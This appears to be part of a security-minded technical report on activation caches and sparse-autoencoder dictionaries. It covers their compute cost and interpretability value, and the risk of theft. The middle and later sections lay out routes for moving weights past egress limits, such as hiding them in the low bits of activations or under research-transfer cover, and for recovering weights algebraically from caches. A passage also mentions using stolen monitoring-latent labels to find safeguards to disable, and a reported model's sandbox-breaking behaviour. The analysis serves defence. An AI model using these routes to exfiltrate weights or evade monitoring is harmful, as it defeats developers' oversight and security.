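Using the GPT-4 dictionary's reconstructions preserves 98.2 per cent of the model's performance, on a scale where replacing the activations with zeros preserves none. Gao and colleagues consider this measure too generous, because zeros damage the model so badly that even a poor dictionary scores well. They prefer a comparison with pretraining compute. With the reconstructions, GPT-4 performs only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

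### A worked example

OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's activations, so the cost of its dictionary is secret as well. Assume, purely for illustration, that the width is 12,288, the same as GPT-3's. The encoder and decoder each have one weight for every combination of a latent and a position in the activation. With 16.8 million latents, this makes

$$2 \times 12{,}288 \times 16.8 \text{ million} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{11}$$

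parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-3 has. Training on 40 billion tokens without sparse kernels would take about $10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. With the full sixfold saving, it would take about $1.65 \times 10^{22}$.

Memory is the other constraint. The program needs to store five numbers for every parameter:

- the weight itself
- its latest gradient, which gives the direction of the next adjustment
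- two running averages of past gradients, kept by Adam, the standard training method that Gao and colleagues used
- a running average of the weight, which made their training slightly less sensitive to the learning rate.

These take up about 8 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI split their largest dictionary into 512 parts, so if each part had its own GPU, each GPU would need about 16 gigabytes. They processed 131,072 tokens at a time, and the strengths for those tokens would fill another 4 terabytes at 16 bits each before the program discards the small ones. An 80-gigabyte GPU could hold several parts, so they may have split the dictionary into 512 parts mainly for speed.

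If each of 512 GPUs performed $10^{14}$ useful FLOP per second, the run would take nearly four days with sparse kernels and about three weeks without them.

### Splitting the work

Developers often split a large language model across GPUs by layer, but an autoencoder has only two layers, so Gao and colleagues gave each GPU a share of the latents instead. Every GPU receives the whole batch of activations and computes the strengths of its own latents. The GPUs then compare their strongest latents to find the $K$ largest overall, and add their partial reconstructions together.

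The alternative is to give every GPU a full copy of the dictionary and a different part of the batch. A dictionary with 410 billion parameters would not fit on one GPU, and even if it did, the GPUs would have to combine 410 billion gradients after every batch. In the worked example, a batch of reconstructions contains 1.6 billion numbers, so splitting the dictionary across GPUs reduces the data they have to combine by a factor of about 250.

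The best way to split training across chips depends on the dictionary's size. Lieberum and colleagues split the batch for their smallest dictionaries, which had about 16,000 latents. They did this because copying activations onto the chips took longer than training on them, and splitting the batch gave each chip less to copy. For every larger dictionary, they split the latents as far as possible.

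Large batches help too, because the GPUs exchange data less often for the same number of tokens. Earlier projects typically used 2,048 or 4,096 tokens per batch. Gao and colleagues found that much larger batches gave about the same final error if they adjusted the other settings.

If the activation cache cannot leave the secured facility, the facility needs a training cluster as well as disks, with GPUs that can exchange several gigabytes for every batch. Encrypting that traffic may slow it down. Running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so training the dictionary in the worked example takes as much compute per token as running a model with 200 billion active parameters, even with sparse kernels. A facility with just enough GPUs to record the activations in four days might need about as many again to train the dictionary in the same time.

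### From one dictionary to thousands

Developers rarely train just one dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that training the Gemma Scope dictionaries used over 20 per cent as much compute as training GPT-3, or more than $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Google DeepMind (2024) describes the same total as about 15 per cent of the training compute for Gemma 2 9B. At the TPUv3 speed in the timing above, this training would take 30 years on one chip or 11 days on a thousand.

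That total is high because the project trained more than 2,000 dictionaries, and no single one accounts for much of it. Training a dictionary with 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens of Gemma 2 9B activations takes about a day on eight chips. The largest dictionaries for the same model have a million latents and used 16 billion tokens, so each took 16 times as much compute.

Dictionaries that cover several layers at once need even more compute and memory. The decoder of a cross-layer transcoder needs a separate block of weights for each layer's effect on itself and on every later layer, so a model with 26 layers needs 351 blocks, compared with 26 if each layer had its own transcoder. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind used sparse kernels to make the compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of weights still grows with the square of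 the number of layers, so they had to spread the decoder over many chips. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

They also saved time by starting the multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones. McDougall and colleagues used a similar shortcut for chatbots made from pretrained models. They trained the pretrained models' dictionaries a little further on chat data, which takes much less compute than starting again. A developer that frequently updates a model inside a secured facility could perhaps do the same for each version, but would probably have to train new dictionaries from scratch for a newly pretrained model.

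### Is the expense worthwhile?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its work on improving sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether dictionaries could help detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They compared dictionaries with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn a single direction in the activations from labelled examples. The final test used different datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks. The team had expected dictionaries to do well on this test because a classifier built from a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

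The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier using one latent could not fit the training examples. A classifier using about 20 latents fitted them well but did clearly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar requests. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the dictionary's reconstructions also did worse than those trained on the real activations, which suggests that the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information.

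Smith and colleagues say that this one experiment on one task would not have changed their priorities by itself. Disappointing results from other groups also influenced them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match dictionaries even at tasks where dictionaries had first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a more basic problem. It tested four leading types of autoencoder on artificial data made from known features, and three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Real activations may have a different structure, but the result makes the 65 per cent of variance explained for Claude 3 Sonnet much less reassuring.

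Google DeepMind kept using the method despite this. Smith and colleagues found dictionaries useful for noticing accidental differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets, though they thought they could have found these in other ways. They wanted to keep dictionaries as one tool among several and suggested accepting somewhat lower quality to reduce the large initial cost of training. Nine months later, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues were still interested in using dictionaries to debug strange behaviour, but were less interested in inventing new kinds of dictionary.

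Anthropic has continued to use sparse autoencoders on its frontier models. The system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 lists sparse autoencoder features among the practical tools it tried for investigating the model's behaviour. Anthropic then trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods. The latents included ones for guilt over wrongdoing, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. Anthropic also drew on interpretability research to assess the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), though the article doesn't name the methods.

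Anthropic evidently considers dictionaries worth the compute, but a method that needs less of it might have found the same things. Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two sides in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argue that dictionaries may be a poor choice for detecting or changing a concept researchers already know, but are especially good at revealing concepts that nobody thought to look for. This fits the evidence fairly well, since detecting harmful requests has a known target, while auditing a new frontier model means looking for problems that nobody has described yet.

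Smith and colleagues trained their probes on 4,046 prompts, and a probe that read one activation from each prompt did about as well as any other. At 14 kilobytes per activation, those examples would take up less than 60 megabytes, and training a probe on them takes hardly any compute. A developer would build a large cache or a second cluster to search for unknown dangers, and may not need either if it only wants to monitor its model for known ones.

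## Size calculations: copying out a cache compared with copying out the weights

The size of a file and the bandwidth of the network connection set the minimum time needed to steal it. Most leading developers don't publish the size of their weights or their activation caches. Both sizes are available for Kimi K2 Thinking, because Moonshot AI released the weights and Goodfire reported the size of a cache.

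### The cache and the weights

In symbols, a cache takes up

$$\text{size} = T \times n \times b \times S$$

bytes, where $T$ is the number of tokens, $n$ the width of the activation, $b$ the bytes per number and $S$ the number of sites. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, gives a width of 7,168 and 61 layers. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, one activation takes up 14,336 bytes, so 3 billion tokens at one layer come to 43 TB. Goodfire's cache took up about 33 TB after compression, roughly a quarter less.

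The weights are far smaller than the cache. Willison (2025) reports in *Kimi K2 Thinking* that the model is a 594 GB download, compared with 1.03 TB for the original Kimi K2, which also has a trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes the difference to the newer model's use of 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. The download is larger than the 500 GB that a trillion 4-bit numbers would need because Moonshot AI uses 4 bits only for the model's "experts", the interchangeable blocks that hold most of its parameters.

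Goodfire's cache is therefore about 55 times as large as the weights. A cache of the same tokens at all 61 layers would take up about 2 petabytes, or 3,400 times the size of the weights.

The ratio is much higher for small models, because activation width grows more slowly than the number of weights. At 16 bits, the weights of Gemma 2 9B take up about 18 GB, so the 110 TB cache for one of its sites is about 6,000 times as large. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes the company's weights as "multi-terabyte". If they took up 3 TB, for example, a 33 TB cache would be only 11 times as large.

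### Copying times

The table shows how long a thief would need to copy each file over a connection of 1 gigabit a second and over one of 10 megabits a second. These times are for a thief who can use the whole connection without interruption.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking's weights | 594 GB | 79 minutes | 5.5 days |
| Goodfire's cache, one layer | 33 TB | 3 days | 10 months |
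| All of Gemma Scope's activations | 20 PiB | 5.7 years | 571 years |

These times apply only to theft over a network. Someone who can carry equipment out of the building could fit the weights on a portable drive and Goodfire's cache on two large hard disks, but would need nearly a thousand of those disks for Gemma Scope's activations.

### Egress limits

An egress limit, like the ones RAND proposes, caps outgoing data. It can work even after an attacker has broken in and found the weights, because the attacker still has to send them out. The limit gives the developer time to notice the theft and cut the connection. It works best when the rate is low and someone is watching the traffic.

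Anthropic introduced such a limit in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These are meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, among others, but not state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, many of them standard practice elsewhere, but calls the egress limit experimental and its first version "preliminary". One early benefit was that the limit made Anthropic find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

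Anthropic says in its announcement of the protections that it expects to lower the rate over time, until stealing the weights without detection becomes very difficult. It does not appear to have published the rate, so outsiders cannot tell which column of the table is closer to its practice.

The limit was still in place in 2026. Anthropic's February report lists it first among ten notable controls. The August report also lists ten, including the egress limit, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on ai.rud.is, a security blog. The public version omits caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so the egress limit may have undisclosed exceptions.

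Anthropic has also considered isolating its machines completely. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small prototype that would include isolated networks with "green lines", meaning limited remote connections. By October, Anthropic (2026) had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity, though the work largely excluded physical security. It planned to start running inference in isolated environments soon, but did not say whether interpretability research would move there too.

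RAND's proposed caps are much tighter than either speed in the table. Its SL4 example, a yearly cap of 5 per cent of the weights' size, would allow 30 GB a year for Kimi K2 Thinking, which is on average much slower than a dial-up modem. At that rate, stealing the weights would take 20 years and stealing Goodfire's cache more than 1,100. RAND's SL5 figure is a fixed 50 GB a month, so it protects smaller files less well. Under that cap, stealing the weights would take a year and stealing the cache 55 years.

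### Stealing part of a cache

A whole cache takes much longer to copy than the weights, but that doesn't mean it needs less protection, because a thief may not need all of it. The weights of Kimi K2 Thinking take up 594 GB. At 16 bits, about 41 million activations from one layer of the model take up the same space, so they take as long to copy. The text that produced them would add less than 200 MB.

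A partial copy of the weights is probably of little use, since a model with half its layers missing does not work. Part of a cache is still a usable sample, particularly if the developer has already shuffled it. If an egress limit holds a thief to 10 Mbit/s and the security team cuts the connection after two days, the thief can copy 216 GB, which is 36 per cent of the weights or 15 million intact activations.

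Developers store caches in a way that makes it easy to take a small part. Lieberum and colleagues saved theirs in files of 10 to 20 GiB. For Gemma 2 9B, each file would hold roughly 0.7 to 1.5 million activations, and a thief could copy one in under three minutes at 1 Gbit/s.

A thief can also reduce the precision before copying. At 4 bits per number, the 594 GB would hold 166 million activations. All 3 billion activations would come to about 11 TB, which would take just under a day to copy at 1 Gbit/s. Yeung's tests showed that 4-bit compression can change what a dictionary learns, but nobody seems to have tested how much that would matter to a thief.

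Weights can be compressed too. *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF*, ubergarm's collection of unofficial compressed versions, lists one of 388 GiB (417 GB), which would take 56 minutes to copy at 1 Gbit/s instead of 79. But the thief has to shrink every parameter without damaging the model too much, whereas with a cache they can leave out most of the activations.

Larger models make this problem worse. A sample as large as the model's own weights would hold 2.5 million 16-bit activations for Gemma 2 9B and 41 million for Kimi K2 Thinking. A cap set as a percentage of the weights' size therefore allows more activations out as models grow. Even RAND's 5 per cent cap would allow about 2 million a year from Kimi K2 Thinking, although RAND's other SL4 rules should prevent a program from releasing any.

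To make copying out a million activations as slow as copying out the weights, a developer would have to lower the bandwidth limit by a factor of about 41, from 10 Mbit/s to roughly 0.24 Mbit/s. Protecting a smaller sample would require an even lower limit, which at some point would make ordinary work impossible.

We can calculate how long stolen activations would take to copy, but their usefulness depends on what the thief wants to do with them. The activations needed to train probes like those of Smith and colleagues would take less than a minute to copy, even at 10 Mbit/s. A small dictionary like the one Koriagin and colleagues trained on 20 million distinct activations would require 287 GB at Kimi K2 Thinking's width, about half the size of the weights. A large dictionary would require billions of activations. Experiments are needed to find out how many activations it would take to distil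 a useful copy of the model.

### Research transfers as cover

An egress limit is most useful when little data normally leaves. If a developer records activations on secured machines and trains its dictionaries elsewhere, large transfers become routine. Sending out one cache like Goodfire's every month would use about 100 Mbit/s on average. Copying out the weights as well would add less than 2 per cent to that month's traffic.

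Anthropic describes its egress limit as relying partly on spotting unusual bandwidth use. It does not discuss research transfers in that context, but a 594 GB theft should be much easier to notice on a connection that normally carries a few gigabytes than on one that carries 33 TB a month. The developer would also have to raise the limit for everyone or exempt the research team, and a thief who took over the exempt account could use it to send out the weights.

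The problem is greater if the trainer reads directly from a cache inside the secured machines. A connection running at 1 GiB per second, the rate Lieberum and colleagues needed for one sparse autoencoder, could carry Kimi K2 Thinking's weights out in about nine minutes.

A developer could set up a separate channel that accepts only activations. Uncompressed activations have a fixed size, so the developer would know how much data to expect and could block anything extra. A thief would then have to replace some activations with pieces of the weights. To catch this, the developer could rerun the model on a random sample of the tokens and compare the results with the activations sent out. The weights would replace about 1.4 per cent of the 3 billion activations, so checking 330 at random would miss the substitution about one time in a hundred.

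A more careful thief could hide the weights inside genuine activations. Changing the lowest bit of a 16-bit number alters it only slightly, and the developer might mistake the change for the small differences that can occur when a model runs twice on the same input. With 7,168 numbers per activation, the lowest bits of the whole cache could hold 2.7 TB, more than four times the size of the weights. Rounding every number to a lower precision as it leaves would erase data hidden this way if the thief does not control the machine that does the rounding, but it might also reduce the quality of the dictionaries.

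Training inside the secured machines avoids these transfers, but the finished dictionary may still be too large for a strict egress limit. A dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking with 131,000 latents would be under 4 GB at 16 bits per parameter. With 34 million latents, the size of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, it would be nearly 1 TB, which is larger than the model's weights. Under RAND's 5 per cent cap, researchers could copy out only about a million latents each year, so they would have to use the 34-million-latent dictionary inside the secured machines as well.

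## Mathematical analysis: when cached activations determine the weights

When a cache contains both the vectors that went into a weight matrix and the vectors that came out, ordinary algebra can recover the weights without any training. Nobody appears to have published such a calculation on a real activation cache, so estimates of what particular caches would yield are inferences from the models' published designs.

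### One linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix:

$$\mathbf{y} = W\mathbf{x}$$

Suppose $W$ is a $2 \times 2$ matrix, and the recorded inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ have outputs $(2, 5)$ and $(3, 9)$. The first output is the left column of $W$. Subtracting it from the second output gives the right column, $(1, 4)$. These two pairs determine $W$ because the inputs are two-dimensional and neither input is a multiple of the other.

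With $n$ dimensions, it takes $n$ pairs whose inputs are independent, meaning that no input is a combination of the others. If there are more pairs than that, least squares finds the matrix with the smallest total squared error:

$$\hat{W} = YX^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}$$

The columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and outputs, respectively. Kimi K2 Thinking has a width of 7,168, so a square matrix of that width takes up 103 MB at 16 bits per weight. The 7,168 input-output pairs needed to recover the matrix take up about 205 MB, which a thief could copy in under three minutes at 10 Mbit/s.

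Recorded activations contain rounding errors. Errors in the outputs tend to average out as the number of pairs grows, but errors in the inputs bias the estimated weights however many pairs there are, especially in directions where the activations hardly vary. Coarse compression of a cache would therefore make recovery less accurate. Low-precision weights are easier to recover, though, because a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values and a rough estimate may be enough to pick the right one.

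### A cache from one site

Many caches contain no such pairs. Templeton and colleagues recorded Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream at one layer, and Goodfire did the same with Kimi K2 Thinking. Each vector in these caches is the output of the earlier layers and the input to the later ones. The caches don't include the earlier layers' inputs or the later layers' outputs, so any number of different later layers would be consistent with them.

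If the thief also has the text, they can pair the input tokens with the activations they produce partway through the model. But there may be dozens of nonlinear layers in between, so the thief could only approximate those layers by training on the pairs.

A thief could recover weights more easily by choosing the inputs, but the examples in a cache were chosen by somebody else. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that someone who can send any input to a single attention head can recover its parameters exactly, with a number of queries that grows with the square of the width. The method starts with one-token sequences, where attention has nothing to mix, and then uses two-token sequences, which keep the equations simple enough to solve. Learning the same head from random examples is much harder, and the known guarantees depend on assumptions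 about the data or the training.

Activations cached before the first layer would be an exception. Each is usually the token's row in the model's embedding table, perhaps rescaled, so a cache with token labels would directly contain part of the weights.

### A transcoder cache

A transcoder cache holds both ends of an MLP, but the MLP is not linear. In many current models it has this form:

$$\mathbf{y} = W_o\big(\phi(W_g\mathbf{x}) \odot (W_u\mathbf{x})\big)$$

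Here $\phi$ is a smooth function applied to each number, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors position by position. No known formula gives the three matrices from recorded pairs. A thief would have to guess them, measure the error and adjust, as in ordinary training.

A block with $m$ hidden units has $3nm$ weights, and each pair supplies $n$ equations, so a thief needs at least $3m$ pairs to recover them. For 16,000 hidden units, that is 48,000 pairs, and a cache may hold billions. The search is difficult because it can settle on wrong weights that fit the data fairly well.

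Weights can be recovered when the inputs can be chosen. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) tests this on MLP blocks taken out of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and queried directly. The method uses tiny changes in the input to find candidate directions for $W_g$, then compares the outputs for $\mathbf{x}$ and $-\mathbf{x}$ to separate the remaining unknowns. On six Qwen layers computed at high precision, the median error was below 0.001 per cent for the 128 outputs tested. At the lower precisions that models normally use, it was between 0.3 and 4.6 per cent, and no run reproduced every stored weight.

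Shi and Fu say that their method is not an attack on a deployed model, because nobody knows how to work out a block's responses from the model's final output. A transcoder cache would supply those responses, but only for inputs that occurred in the text. These will almost never include both $\mathbf{x}$ and $-\mathbf{x}$, or two inputs that differ by a tiny amount in one position. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) also assumes that the attacker can choose the inputs. Even so, a thief might get a good approximation, because fitting one block to known inputs and outputs is a much smaller task than training a whole model.

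### All sites in every layer

Gemma Scope recorded three sites in each layer of the smaller Gemma 2 models. For attention, Lieberum and colleagues saved the joined outputs of the heads just before the attention output matrix, $W_O$, which converts them into a contribution to the residual stream. Gemma 2 then normalises this contribution, which means rescaling it to a standard length and multiplying each position by a learned constant. They did not save the result, but it follows from the other sites by subtraction. The residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

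$$\mathbf{r}_\ell = \mathbf{r}_{\ell-1} + \mathbf{a}_\ell + \mathbf{m}_\ell$$

where $\mathbf{a}_\ell$ is the contribution from attention and $\mathbf{m}_\ell$ the one from the MLP. The cache contains everything in this equation except $\mathbf{a}_\ell$. If $\mathbf{z}_\ell$ stands for the recorded head outputs, then

$$\mathbf{a}_\ell = \frac{1}{s}\,D\,W_O\,\mathbf{z}_\ell$$

where $D$ contains the learned constants and $s$ is a scaling factor that differs from token to token. Each token therefore adds one unknown and $n$ equations. In principle, slightly more tokens than $\mathbf{z}_\ell$ has positions are enough to determine $DW_O$ up to one overall factor, which the normalisation would remove anyway. So the attention output matrix does lie between cached quantities, at least in every layer after the first, which has no recorded residual stream before it.

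The result would be less precise than in the simple linear case. One layer usually adds only a small part of the residual stream, so isolating that part by subtraction magnifies rounding errors. If attention contributes 5 per cent of the stream, an error of 0.2 per cent in the stream becomes an error of 4 per cent in the contribution. Using many more tokens should average out most of this error. The 41 matrices that a thief could recover from Gemma 2 9B hold about 530 million weights, or 6 per cent of the model, if they are roughly square.

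The same subtraction also applies to much smaller caches. Subtracting an MLP's output from the residual stream just after the MLP gives the residual stream just before it, and normalising that gives the MLP's input. A developer who records the MLP output and the residual stream after it in a single layer, intending only to train sparse autoencoders, has in effect made a transcoder cache.

### Final-layer states and output probabilities

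The last matrix in a language model turns the final state $\mathbf{h}$ into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Taking logarithms undoes this except for a constant shared by all tokens, and comparing two tokens removes the constant:

$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (\mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_j)\cdot\mathbf{h}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the matrix's row for token $i$. The relation is linear, so least squares could recover the matrix from a cache of final states and full probabilities. Only one vector would remain undetermined, because adding the same vector to every row doesn't change any probability.

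For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B (a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256), the unembedding matrix has about a billion weights, and 8,192 pairs of final states and output probabilities determine it. The probabilities for one token take up 257 kilobytes at 16 bits each, about 16 times as much as the final state. Sparse autoencoder training does not use the probabilities, so a developer can easily avoid storing them with the final states.

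Even probabilities alone reveal a lot about a model's final layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered part of this layer from commercial models by querying them as a customer would. Their method relies on the vocabulary being much larger than the model's width. There is one logit for each token in the vocabulary, but the logits can vary in only as many independent directions as the final state has dimensions. The team counted those directions by sending random prompts. With Pythia-1.4B, an open model, new answers kept adding directions until there were about 2,048, the model's width. The same calculation gives the final matrix $W$ multiplied by an unknown square matrix $G$.

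Commercial services returned scores for only the few most likely tokens, so Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the other scores using a setting that let customers make chosen tokens more likely.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix (up to $G$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (two versions) | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 and $800 | $2,000 and $8,000 (estimates; not attempted) |

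OpenAI approved the experiment in advance and confirmed the widths. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm from exposing this one layer and no obvious way to extend the method to earlier, nonlinear layers.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, examine how hard it would be to learn more about the final layer from outputs alone. Normalisation places every final state on a sphere, and the last matrix stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, whose shape would reveal much of what $G$ hides. Finding the ellipse for a model with a width of 8,192 takes about 33.6 million outputs, which would cost over $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. By their rough extrapolation, the calculation would then take thousands of years.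 They also note that by 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering these scores, and only for a few models.

A cache with both final states and probabilities would make all of that unnecessary, because the 8,192 pairs give the matrix without $G$.

Final states alone add less to what full probabilities already disclose. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the probabilities determine the final state up to a linear transformation. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) finds that, under standard assumptions, models with the same behaviour have final states that differ only by an invertible linear transformation and a shift. But if a developer's customers see only text, a cache of final states would disclose far more than the product does.

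### Symmetries and experts

Even unlimited data may not determine a model's exact weights. Doubling $W_u$ in the MLP above while halving $W_o$ leaves every output unchanged, and so does reordering the hidden units. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes such symmetries as a limit on identifiability, the extent to which a network's function determines its parameters.

Attention has more of this freedom. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that multiplying a head's value matrix by any invertible matrix leaves the function unchanged if the output matrix is adjusted to compensate. The same holds for the query and key matrices in the original transformer, but the rotary position encoding in many current models leaves much less freedom there. Bhattamishra and colleagues also find that different parameters for several heads can give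 exactly the same function, so their result on recovering a single head does not extend to several heads without further conditions.

These symmetries give a developer little protection, because every equivalent set of weights computes the same function. A thief could probably also continue training the model. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) rescaled pairs of matrices in a small language model without changing its function and then resumed training. The model then predicted text noticeably worse than an unaltered copy, but rebalancing the pairs removed almost all of the difference. Some caches would also break a symmetry. For example, the head outputs in Gemma Scope lie between the value and output matrices, so only one version of the output matrix fits them.

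Mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2 Thinking are harder to recover because a router sends each token to only a few of the experts. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that the model's function does not determine what an expert does with inputs it never receives. This hardly matters to a thief whose copied router makes the same choices. A bigger problem is getting enough data for each expert. If the router picks 8 of 384 experts for each token, an average expert receives one token in 48. That is still about 60 million tokens out of 3 billion, but rarely chosen experts would get far fewer. The recorded output also combines the outputs of several experts, so the thief would have to work out which ones contributed.

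### Shuffling and provenance

All these calculations require the thief to know which vectors belong together. Some need several vectors from one token, and others need the vectors from a whole text. The table assumes that shuffling keeps each token's recorded vectors together but removes every label.

| Weights | What a thief has to match up | After the shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| MLP matrices | The input and output for one token | Still matched |
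| Attention output matrix | Head outputs, MLP output and the residual stream before and after the layer, for one token | Still matched |
| Final matrix | The final state and probabilities for one token | Still matched |
| Query, key and value matrices | The states of all the tokens that a head can attend to, in order | Lost |

The query, key and value matrices differ from the other weights because attention mixes tokens. A head's output for the 500th token of a text can depend on all 499 tokens before it. A thief who doesn't know which vectors came from the same text cannot write down the equations for these matrices. The exact text recovery in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) likewise assumes a state for every position.

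Goodfire's cache preserves this information but covers only one site, so it doesn't contain both the input and the output of any layer. A cache with every site and full provenance would reveal much more than a cache with only one of the two.

Shuffling cannot protect the MLP in a transcoder cache, because the transcoder has to train on matched inputs and outputs. Ordinary sparse autoencoders train on one site at a time, so a developer could shuffle each site's activations in a different order and drop the labels without harming the training. This is probably weak protection on its own, because a layer usually changes the residual stream only slightly, and a thief might match a token's vectors in neighbouring layers by similarity. Keeping different sites in separate stores with separate access would be safer, because someone who broke into one store would not have the vectors from the others.

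Researchers may need provenance only for the activations they use to interpret latents, such as those from Anthropic's set of 100 million tokens. A developer could keep a labelled set of that size inside the secured compute with the weights and send out only shuffled, unlabelled activations for training.

### What a single vector or a dictionary reveals

One complete activation reveals the model's width $n$, which is the number of values in the activation. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish this figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the files also show how many layers there are, a thief can estimate the size of a conventional transformer, which has about $12n^2$ weights per layer. For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, this gives 174 billion, close to the published 175 billion. The estimate fails for mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2 Thinking, where it gives 38 billion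 instead of a trillion.

A trained dictionary also reveals the width, along with the directions it has learned for its site. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled their finished dictionaries to work on raw activations, so the parameters also carry information about the typical size of those activations, which can differ between sites by several orders of magnitude. But a dictionary for one site does not determine the weights, for the same reason that a cache from one site does not. An outsider would also need access to the model's internal activations to read or steer the model with the dictionary's directions.

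Labels on the latents may be more sensitive than the numbers. An outsider could learn what the developer can monitor from a list that includes latents for strategic manipulation or avoiding suspicion, like those Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who had also stolen the weights could use the labelled directions to look for safeguards to switch off.

A trained transcoder reveals more about a model than a sparse autoencoder does because it approximates an MLP, and a set covering every layer would approximate all the model's MLPs. Google DeepMind could publish such sets for Gemma 3 without revealing much because the model's weights were already public. A developer with secret weights would have good reason to guard its transcoders more closely than its sparse autoencoders.

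## Experiments: training a copy of a model from its hidden states

A thief who can't calculate a model's weights from its activations may still be able to use the activations to train a student model. Developers already do this with their own models, mostly to get smaller or faster versions. In this work they usually call the activations hidden states.

### What the student learns from

Ordinary text gives a student one correct token at each position. After "The capital of Australia is", the text contains only "Canberra". A teacher's output probabilities are more informative. The teacher might give "Canberra" 90 per cent and "Sydney" 6 per cent, and the student then also learns which mistake is the most tempting. Output distillation on probabilities usually minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

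$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the student's. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

Hidden states also give the student some of the teacher's intermediate computation. In a model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits of information, while an activation stored at 16 bits per number takes up 131,072 bits. Much of that is redundant or noise, so an activation could be more useful for training than a token of text, but not thousands of times more useful.

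The hidden-state loss measures how far the student's activations are from the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hid}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert P\,\mathbf{s}_t - \mathbf{h}_t \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the teacher's activation for token $t$, $\mathbf{s}_t$ is the student's, and $N$ is the number of tokens. If the student is narrower than the teacher, the two vectors have different dimensions, so a learned matrix $P$ converts one into the other. For a student width of 4,096 and a teacher width of 8,192, $P$ has about 34 million entries. The developer trains $P$ along with the student and discards it afterward.

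*FitNets* (Romero et al., 2014) introduced this kind of projection, training thin image classifiers to match the middle layer of a wider one. *TinyBERT* (Jiao et al., 2019) brought the approach to language models, training a student to match several layers of Google's BERT, along with its attention patterns and outputs.

Matching hidden states lets each layer of the student have its own target, so developers can train the layers separately and in parallel. The drawback is that the student has to organise its computation as the teacher does, which may work poorly for a smaller model.

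### Layer-by-layer training

NVIDIA has used hidden states to make faster versions of Meta's Llama models. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, turned Llama 3.1 70B into a model with 51 billion parameters, Nemotron-51B, that runs up to 2.17 times as fast. The method has four steps:

1. For each of the 80 layers, make several cheaper versions of the attention and MLP parts, starting from the original model's weights.
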